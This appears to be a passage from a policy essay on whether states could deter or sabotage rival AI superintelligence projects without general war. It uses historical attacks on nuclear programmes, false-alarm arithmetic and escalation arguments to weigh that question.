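Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also work without defining it exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" means too little to be a useful threshold, and they want governments to keep discussing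 which developments would provoke them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends deliberate vagueness, in its case to deter foreign attacks on American AI. It proposes a detailed and largely secret policy for officials, with a shorter and less specific public statement.

Vagueness causes less trouble in these cases because the forbidden event is easy to recognise. Everyone notices when a power grid fails. In Abecassis's own example, the United States leaves its response to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan uncertain, but nobody could mistake the invasion for something else. An AI project, however, can cross a red line without any outsider noticing. Courts also settle what "reasonable" means over many cases, but no court does this for rival AI projects.

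Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks fail, a state can use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival carried on, the state could escalate step by step. This would also make mistakes less serious, since a government can forgive a spoiled training run more easily than a bombed data centre. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model's weights could serve the same purpose, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft does nothing to prevent the original developer from losing control of its AI.

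Sabotage can work as a warning only if the victim knows that it was deliberate and why it was done, and an attack that looks like an ordinary fault reveals neither. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is limited, but it suggests that governments might come to accept sabotage as routine. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

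Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since frightened governments would be guessing about each other's projects anyway, and might guess worse without agreed warnings. But this does not make denial easier, because a state must still decide what to attack.

### How often an alarm would be false

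Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. An intelligence service catches 90 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and probably generous. On average the service will raise

1 × 0.90 = 0.90 true alarms

19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false alarms

so about half of its alarms are false. It is right about 95 per cent of harmless projects, but there are 19 of them and only one dangerous project. The chance that it flags the dangerous project and no other is 0.90 × 0.95^19, or about one in three.

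If none of the 20 projects is dangerous, the same service will still raise one false alarm on average. A government that takes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of China seriously might think there is an even chance that its rival has no dangerous project. At those odds, slightly less than a third of its alarms would be true.

The service could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If it then flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects but missed 40 per cent of dangerous ones, about three quarters of its alarms would be correct. Arnold thinks either error could be disastrous, because a false alarm might start a war and a missed project might let the rival dominate. Waiting for more information could reduce both errors, but it leaves less time in which an attack would still help.

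False alarms also raise the benefit that a state must expect before an attack is worthwhile. The earlier formula for that benefit, (I + r × D) ÷ p, divides an attack's cost and risk by its chance of success, and assumes that the target is dangerous. Attacking a harmless project carries the same costs and risks but prevents nothing. If q is the chance that the alarm is true, the required benefit becomes

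(I + r × D) ÷ (p × q)

In the example, q is about 0.49, so the required benefit roughly doubles. With the earlier figures, it rises from about 3 to about 6 if the risk of nuclear retaliation is 1 per cent, and from 30 to about 62 if the risk is 20 per cent.

### How uncertainty widens the attack

A state that cannot tell which project is dangerous can compensate by attacking more projects. The table shows how many of the 20 projects it would have to attack, on average, for at least a 90 per cent chance of hitting the dangerous one.

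| What the attacker knows | Projects attacked |
|---|---|
| Exactly which project is dangerous | 1 |
| Its service catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones | About 2 |
| Its service catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 50% of harmless ones | About 10 |
| Nothing about any of them | 18 |

To be certain, it would have to attack all 20. The attacks in the strike model are this broad, destroying most of a country's chips regardless of which project uses them. The attacker needs little knowledge of the rival's models but must hit several dozen targets. Mazarr refers to hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and doubts that either side could hit so many without nuclear weapons. If there are that many, denial loses much of the advantage of having fewer targets than a disarming strike on Russia, which has 799 fixed targets.

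The government of a country hit by a broad attack would also have little reason to believe that the attacker wanted only to stop one training run, because banks, hospitals and armed forces share data centres with AI developers. The early red lines that Abecassis prefers have the same drawback. A state can see a chip plant being built long before it can judge a model, but destroying the plant harms every industry that needs its chips.

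Uncertainty may be especially hard on the weaker side. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war over AGI unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. This may be partly because a country that already has AGI knows from its own work what a dangerous project looks like, while a country that is behind has to guess. China may be able to guess better than most if, as Arnold believes, security at most Western laboratories is remarkably lax.

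## What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since the 1940s. A state can make the explosive material for a bomb by enriching uranium, usually in centrifuges that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope a bomb needs, or by producing plutonium in a reactor. Both methods require large, specialised plants that another state may be able to find and destroy. Attacks on these plants are the closest historical precedent for denying a rival a dangerous technology without conquering it.

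The first attacks on a nuclear programme took place in the Second World War. German reactor research depended on heavy water, a rare form of water made at a plant in occupied Norway. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes a British commando raid that failed in 1942 and Allied bombing in November 1943 that set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies could keep attacking because they were already at war with Germany, whereas Israel, in its later raids on Iraq and Syria, wanted to strike once and avoid a war.

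### The Osirak reactor in Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. As a military operation, the raid was almost exactly what supporters of denial hope for. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not retaliate, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards.

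The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions was less favourable. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to gain expertise, not to produce plutonium for weapons. International inspectors monitored the reactor, so Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had diverted plutonium. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the raid Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site. Israel remained unaware of the new work for most of the 1980s, according to a 2005 Carnegie Endowment article, which quotes the scholar Avner Cohen calling the raid's success "profoundly and strategically deceptive".

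The raid did make Iraq's task harder, because Iraq now had to enrich uranium, which took longer. Its programme was also very inefficient. Ten years later Iraq had no bomb, though Braut-Hegghammer judges that it was on the threshold of being able to build one.

To estimate how long Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb, one would have to know what Saddam would have done with the reactor intact. If he would have started a weapons programme anyway, the raid delayed it. But if the raid persuaded him to start one, as Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests, it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The 1991 Gulf War later interrupted the programme, but Israel could not have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait.

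### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but refused because he believed an attack without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists international sanctions, missile fire on Israeli cities and all-out war among the risks of such raids.

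Israel did not publicly admit its 2007 attack on Syria's al-Kibar reactor until 2018. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and bulldozed what was left. Israel's silence and Syria's denial let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating without admitting a humiliation. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid. No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011.

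The attack on Syria's programme is the clearest success on record, but it depended on unusual conditions. Syria had one crucial plant, needed foreign help to build it and had reason to keep it secret. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state at this early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, whereas a state that has mastered every step of making nuclear fuel may respond by rushing to build a bomb. She expects mixed results for states between these stages. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and it does not fit Iraq well, whose programme was also at an early stage when it was attacked in 1981.

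### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt at denial without bombs. Investigators and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility. The software entered the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. Meanwhile it showed the operators normal readings, so they had trouble finding the cause.

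The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran may have lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines within months. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials believed the programme had been delayed by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputed this in 2013 because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown over the same period. The officials' estimate may still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but that is hard to check.

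Iran later gave up far more centrifuges under an agreement than it had lost to Stuxnet. In 2015 it accepted inspections and took about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges out of use in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The American-led coalition bombed Iraq for 43 days in 1991 without destroying its nuclear programme. Many bombs missed, and the United States did not know where some of the sites were, or even that they existed. The programme ended only after the war, when United Nations inspectors went from site to site and destroyed the equipment.

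Iraq admitted weapons inspectors because it had lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and of lifting sanctions. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States used force again. In 1993 it fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant that had survived the war, which greatly reduced Iraq's remaining capacity to use one enrichment method. In December 1998 American and British aircraft attacked Iraq for four days, but according to Fuhrmann they seem to have hit only one site of any importance to the nuclear programme. The inspectors had left just before the attack and stayed away for almost four years.

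Denial nevertheless lasted about 12 years, the longest in the record. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the American government after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had decayed since then. Denial required Iraq's defeat in war, inspectors with wide powers to search, and a trade embargo. A state could not easily impose any of these on a nuclear power.

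Iraq's nuclear programme no longer existed by 2003, but the United States still invaded partly to stop it. American leaders said that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, and Iraq's years of obstruction made its denials hard to believe. They also wanted to remove Saddam's government, which a 1998 law had made American policy.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, attacking nuclear sites, air defences, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of their heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, and Natanz. Cruise missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days.

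Officials soon gave very different estimates of the damage. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild the main sites. The Pentagon put the delay at up to two years. But a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which reached the press within days, put it at only a few months. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

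The estimates partly measured different things. Replacing an underground plant takes much longer than setting up a few surviving centrifuges elsewhere, and a state that already has highly enriched uranium may not need the whole plant.

Later evidence on the plants supports the longer estimates. In autumn 2025 Grossi told the Associated Press that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium, although satellites had recorded movement near its stockpile (Castanet's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*). In October 2026, after a second round of attacks, he said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

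The strikes reduced what Iran could make, but they also left other governments knowing much less about what it already had. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day before the strikes, but Iran has since shut them out of everything except the Bushehr power station. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to around 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs. The inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss 2026) reports that they had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

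Foreign reactions were mild. Russia condemned the American strikes as illegal, but Lawfare found that many countries accepted them, partly because they were limited in scope.

### Whether denial led to the 2026 war

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but Iran and the United States were still exchanging fire in November (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

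Trump has always said that the war was meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. This is plausible, because uranium was missing and a government that could no longer inspect Iran's stockpile had reason to fear what might be happening to it. Trump has also demanded that Iran hand the uranium over.

Other facts point to wider aims. Removing a uranium stockpile does not require killing a head of state. Iran was not visibly enriching uranium in the months after the first strikes, and Trump had already declared the programme destroyed. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* reported in June that talks after the war began concentrated on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. In November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal with Iran, although nobody had accounted for the uranium.

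Most likely, denial was the stated reason for the war, while hostility to the Iranian government shaped how the attackers fought it. The evidence cannot show whether the war would have happened without the nuclear programme. Either answer casts doubt on the idea that denial can stay separate from defeat. If the attackers went to war to finish what they began in June 2025, a limited attack led to a much larger one within nine months. If they went to war for other aims, a defender has good reason to doubt an attacker who claims to want only denial.

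The war has also made a settlement harder to reach. Iran refuses to readmit the inspectors as long as the United States threatens to attack it. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran argues that the reward could turn inspectors into spies.

### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

While only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own. Government papers from the period contain the reasons for restraint that Winter-Levy gave, public disapproval and reluctance to be the aggressor, as well as doubt that an attack would work.

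In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the government surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in April 1950, reached a similar conclusion and called a surprise attack "repugnant to many Americans". The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb in August 1949, although American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

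The documents concern general war, because the United States had no realistic plan for bombing only the Soviet nuclear programme. It knew little about where the plants were, and its bombers and atomic weapons suited attacks on cities. Denial therefore required something close to military defeat. Satellites have since made large sites much easier to find, so this case is weaker evidence of what a state could do to data centres today.

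### The plans against China

By the early 1960s the United States could choose between attacking China's nuclear sites and fighting China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously the US government considered attacking only the sites. President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade, and he mused about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy the few Chinese facilities.

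The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were more cautious. In April 1963 they advised that using overt force without Soviet support was unrealistic because China might retaliate and the conflict might escalate. In July, Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

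American officials then looked at what they could do without Moscow. The government of Taiwan offered commandos, but Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant sites without being shot down, and he did not want another failure like the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

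Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, completed the most thorough study in April 1964. He saw real benefits in destroying the Chinese sites, chiefly that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs of their own. But he listed several objections:

- The United States might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences.
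- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Foreign governments would condemn an unprovoked attack, and some would see it as a refusal to accept China as a major power.
- Even during a war elsewhere in Asia, Chinese or Soviet leaders could mistake raids deep inside China for the start of a larger attack.

Johnson also doubted that the danger justified these risks. He thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. George Rathjens, an official at the American arms control agency, later objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

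On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers left open an attack on China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. Johnson was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid fighting China over Vietnam. His officials approached the Soviet ambassador again, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

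Analysis of the fallout then showed how poorly the Americans had understood their target. The CIA had expected a plutonium bomb, probably after 1964, with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb contained enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson had written in his study that this plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced suitable uranium by January. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked war without hitting the plant that supplied the bomb.

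Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They wrote knowing that China became a cautious nuclear power. A government worried about AI does not know how a rival would use superintelligence, and a cautious rival might still lose control of it.

### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that past violent conflict between two states made an attack more likely. Attackers also worried more about authoritarian governments, which they expected to use nuclear weapons more recklessly. Other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, but they did not test whether it held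 under different assumptions.

The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation kept states from attacking. But records of individual decisions, including the China papers and other cases in Fuhrmann's own history, suggest that it sometimes did.

| Attack considered | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Egypt against Israel's Dimona reactor, 1967 | Israel attacked Egypt first |
| Soviet Union against China, 1969 | Unclear, but China already had nuclear weapons |
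| Soviet Union against South Africa, 1970s | The United States did not support it |
| India against Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant, 1982 to 1987 | Partly fear of international condemnation |
| United States against North Korea, 1994 | The expected military costs and a negotiated agreement |

William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea, but the agreement was reached before it had to. A government that fears retaliation may thus still attack if the threat it faces is serious enough.

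The two political scientists also studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime attacks had less effect, because bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that gained time came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gave the attacker the least justification. A state planning to bomb chip plants or data centres before anyone had built a dangerous AI would have the same problem.

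In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also thought an attack was unlikely to achieve much, because Iran had spread out its sites and had the experts to rebuild quickly. The two countries exchanged missile fire in 2024, and the attack followed a year later. Fuhrmann and Kreps were right that Iran might have sites nobody else knew about, but so far it has not visibly rebuilt. Fear of another attack may have held it back more than a lack of ability.

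### The selection problem

States have attacked nuclear programmes in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann records one exception, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, but they landed nowhere near it. These cases therefore provide some evidence of how long an attack can delay a programme, but almost none of how a nuclear power would respond to losing a project it considered vital.

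Governments mostly avoided attacks that they expected to lead to a large war, so the consequences of such attacks are missing from the data. This bias makes denial look safer than it would be against the United States or China. When Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar, it could treat the danger of nuclear retaliation, r × D in the earlier formula, as nearly zero.

Covert operations may bias the record the other way, since sabotage may have delayed some programmes more than historians know. Victims do not report sabotage they never discover, and an attacker that wants to use a method again has no reason to disclose it.

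### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear programmes in these cases belonged to governments, whereas companies own most frontier AI projects. Attacking a company's data centre harms shareholders and customers in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own. Threatening a government may also fail to stop a company that the government does not fully control. But a company can sometimes move its work abroad or abandon a project that has become too risky, which a government seeking a bomb would seldom do.

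Most data centres also have ordinary commercial uses, so destroying one could disrupt services such as banking, which the loss of the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors did not. Syria kept quiet about losing al-Kibar, but a government could not do the same after losing a large data centre if millions of people noticed that their services had failed.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. The 2015 agreement set Iran's limit at 3.67 per cent, so everyone could recognise 60 per cent as a breach. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous an AI model is. There is also no treaty limiting AI that compares with the one behind nuclear inspections, which most countries have signed and which the IAEA's board used to refer Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

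Data centres also differ from nuclear programmes in how fast they can be rebuilt. Iraq needed a decade to approach a bomb by a new route, and Iran has not visibly repaired its plants in more than a year. Data centres use chips that factories make in large numbers. Iran may have lost a ninth of its centrifuges to Stuxnet. If a country lost the same share of its chips while its compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the short formula gives a delay of less than two months. Chip plants are more like enrichment plants, because both need rare equipment that few suppliers can replace. France could hold back Iraq by refusing to help, and the suppliers of chipmaking machines have similar power over China.

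A trained model is easier to save from an attack than nuclear material. Iran had to store and perhaps move its enriched uranium under satellite surveillance, and it had no backup for any uranium it lost. A developer can copy a model to another site before an attack and keep the original running.

Some differences between AI and nuclear programmes favour denial. A state trying to build its first bomb knows it can be done and can learn from older programmes, but a frontier AI developer may have to find methods that nobody has tried. Large data centres also use far more electricity than a centrifuge plant and are much harder to hide underground. An attacker would probably have less trouble finding the largest AI sites than the United States had finding China's source of uranium in 1964.

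## How a limited attack could become a general war

The attacks on nuclear programmes don't help much in judging whether a strike on a nuclear power's AI projects would stay limited. Critics of denial give several reasons to expect that it would not, and each applies more to some kinds of attack than to others. General war here means one in which two major powers fight with most of their forces and each believes its survival is at stake, whether or not either has used a nuclear weapon.

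### What the target can tell from the first blows

A government under attack has to guess the attacker's aims early, and the start of a denial campaign can look like the start of an invasion. In both cases, the attacker would want to cut power, damage communications and disable the enemy's military computers. An attacker that wanted only to stop an AI project could say so, but a state with larger aims would say the same to delay the response. A warning before the attack would be more convincing, because a state planning an invasion would not want to give up surprise, but the warning would also give the rival time to copy its models to other sites.

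The choice of weapon can add to the confusion. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to hit American data centres with long-range missiles that the United States would know were non-nuclear. American officers would have to judge whether the missiles were nuclear before they landed. This might make China especially reluctant to use them. The United States has a similar problem, since some of its bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

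Cyberattacks avoid this problem but cause another, because a hacker who has entered a power company's network to spy on it looks much like one preparing to shut it down. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND is certain that some such attacks are too small or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. But he expects the threshold to be uncertain in advance, and not just to the attacker, since the defending government may not know its own limit until an attack crosses it.

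A government that trusts its second-strike forces can wait to see whether more attacks follow. Misreading the first attack is therefore most dangerous when leaders think they could lose their nuclear weapons by waiting.

### Air defences and command systems

To bomb sites deep inside a major power, an attacker may first have to disable the radars, missile batteries and command posts that protect them. Some of these may also serve the rival's nuclear forces.

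In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined this danger in an American war with China over Taiwan. Some Chinese nuclear forces are close to conventional ones or share support systems with them. An American campaign meant only to win the conventional war could therefore weaken China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Talmadge argued that the risk of nuclear escalation depends both on this physical threat and on what Chinese leaders come to believe about American aims during the war. If they thought the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces, they might see limited nuclear use as their least bad choice.

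James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that a country could mistake an attack meant to win a conventional battle for preparation for a nuclear strike. Satellites that detect nuclear launches can also help intercept conventional missiles, and some communication systems carry both nuclear and non-nuclear orders, so an enemy might attack them for conventional reasons. The American government said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their warning and command systems.

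The longer the delay an attacker wants, the more likely its attack is to threaten the rival's nuclear forces by accident. Hackers can corrupt a training run without bombing radars, and Ukrainian drones reached Russian data centres despite nearby air defences. But the largest attack in the strike model, which destroys 90 per cent of new compute every month, would probably require access to the rival's airspace for years. An attacker could try to spare the systems that the nuclear forces use, but governments keep secret which ones they are.

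Governments may also station air defences at data centres. According to the Modern War Institute article, the largest ones, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, will become national strategic assets that need defending. If soldiers guard a data centre, an attacker may have to kill some of them to reach it.

### Data centres that banks and armies share

The same data centre may train AI models, process bank payments and run military software. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that commercial data centres supporting military AI may sometimes count as military objectives under the laws of war. The article was published after Iran's strikes on Amazon and after reports that AI-assisted systems had helped American forces find and rank roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Its argument could help an attacker justify striking a data centre, but it also gives the victim a reason to treat the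 strike as an attack on its armed forces.

Iran's strikes in the Gulf may have been less provocative in this respect than a strike on American soil would be. Just Security identified no public reports that the United States used data centres in the region to store military data or run AI. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States, unless it is on a military site or an official approves an exception. An attacker that bombed large data centres in the United States might therefore destroy military data unintentionally.

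Losing shared data centres could push the victim to escalate in two ways. Commanders who had lost some of their computing might fear a second attack while they were weak, and want to act first. Political leaders would also face a public that had lost services such as banking, as customers did after the attacks on Amazon and Yandex. A government could much more easily keep quiet about a ruined training run.

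Governments could reduce the risk of escalation by training frontier models at sites that don't also serve banks or armies. But the owners would lose the income from other customers, and an attacker could identify the sites more easily. A state that expected to be attacked might prefer to train its models at shared sites.

### Why a decisive technology is worth a war

The three dangers above depend on mistakes or side effects. The most serious objection to limited denial is that the victim might fully understand the attack and still go to war over it.

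In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American race to superintelligence on its own terms. That case assumes that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. If both assumptions hold, a rival that expects to lose the race may rationally risk war to stop the leader. It might choose a limited attack in the hope of a limited response. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the availability of non-nuclear attacks could therefore make a strike more likely.

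They find only three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The state might hide its project, though they think this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might expect to win the race, but it would have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

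The same assumptions apply to the state under attack, so losing a few buildings would not make it give up its own project. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the designers of such games decide how powerful the AI is and the players do not risk their own cities.

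Fearon explained part of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why governments fight when both would be better off with a settlement. One reason is a commitment problem, where a state cannot make a believable promise about its future behaviour. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is the stronger of the two.

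Suppose, with invented figures, that two states are dividing something worth 100.

| Choice | Attacker gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now, before the rival has superintelligence | 60 − 15 = 45 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| An even split that lasts | 50 | 50 |
| No war, and the rival uses its superintelligence | 20 | 80 |

Both sides prefer an even split to war, but once the rival has superintelligence, it can take 80 of the 100 at stake. The attacker knows this, so it chooses a war worth 45 to it over a promise of an even split that will probably leave it with 20.

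A country that launches a limited attack can promise to stop once it has destroyed its rival's AI project, but the rival cannot enforce that promise. The attack also makes the attacker relatively stronger, especially if it continues to develop its own AI, so the rival may prefer to fight while its armed forces are intact. To make the promise believable, the attacker would have to accept some limits too, such as inspections of its own data centres.

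In a chapter of the collection edited at RAND, Fearon doubts that AI will shift power between nuclear states as much as this example assumes. Fearon argues that a state with much better AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Even if missile defences became nearly perfect, the weaker state could smuggle bombs into the other's cities or deliver them by underwater drone. The stronger state might then be unable to take 80, which would give both sides less reason to fight. Fearon therefore thinks the chance of a rival gaining decisive weapons is too small to justify a pre-emptive attack.

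He also compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Before nuclear weapons, he says, such conflicts were more like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. In an auction, a state that has lost its data centres and the battles that followed can still outbid its rival by accepting more risk of nuclear war.

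Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller points out that a government might attack because it expected its rival's AI to be decisive, even if it was wrong. A government that made the same mistake about its own AI would fight just as hard to keep it. Both governments might instead doubt that AI would be decisive. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if China expected to make better use of it.

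Each side's willingness to fight also depends on which one attacks. The usual argument is that the attacker has more to fear than the defender. In their RAND study, however, Burdette and Demelash expect the likelier attacker to be a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly. If they are right, the argument is reversed, because the attacker would be protecting its supremacy and the defender would have more reason to risk war.

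### Retaliation promised in advance

A government that expects attacks on its AI projects has reason to threaten severe retaliation. Mueller explains that a threat to respond in kind might not be enough, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The leader may therefore have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI.

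Such threats are hard to believe, because carrying them out could start a major war. Mueller describes two ways to make them more believable. Leaders can commit themselves in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or they can place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend building data centres far from cities. A government that wants to prevent attacks altogether may thus choose different sites from one that wants any attack to stay small.

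Delaney likewise includes a firm commitment to severe retaliation among the policies that would suit a United States determined to race ahead. The commitment does no harm if it deters China from attacking, but if China attacks anyway, the American president will have less freedom to choose a mild response.

Leaders often ignore their own threats. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have done so many times in the past decade. He also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If he is right, leaders would have to choose to escalate, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could still make that choice because of false beliefs.

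Defensive measures can also add to the danger. Mueller lists attacks on the other side's offensive forces among the ways to protect an AI project, and warns that they could trigger a major war. If both sides plan such attacks, each has a reason to attack first in a crisis.

### RAND's criticism of MAIM and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised several of these problems with MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that abandons its AI project under threat loses about as much as it would from an attack, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

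This last criticism affects whether denial can stay limited, because the threat is weak if the only penalty is losing the project. To strengthen it, the attacker has to threaten something else the rival values, which extends the dispute beyond AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so a state that sabotages it acts in self-defence. They suggest that other states could regard the pursuit of superintelligence for dominance as an act of war. They may be right about the ethics, but the attacked state chooses its response according to its own view of the attack, and few governments accept that bombing their territory is an act of self-defence.

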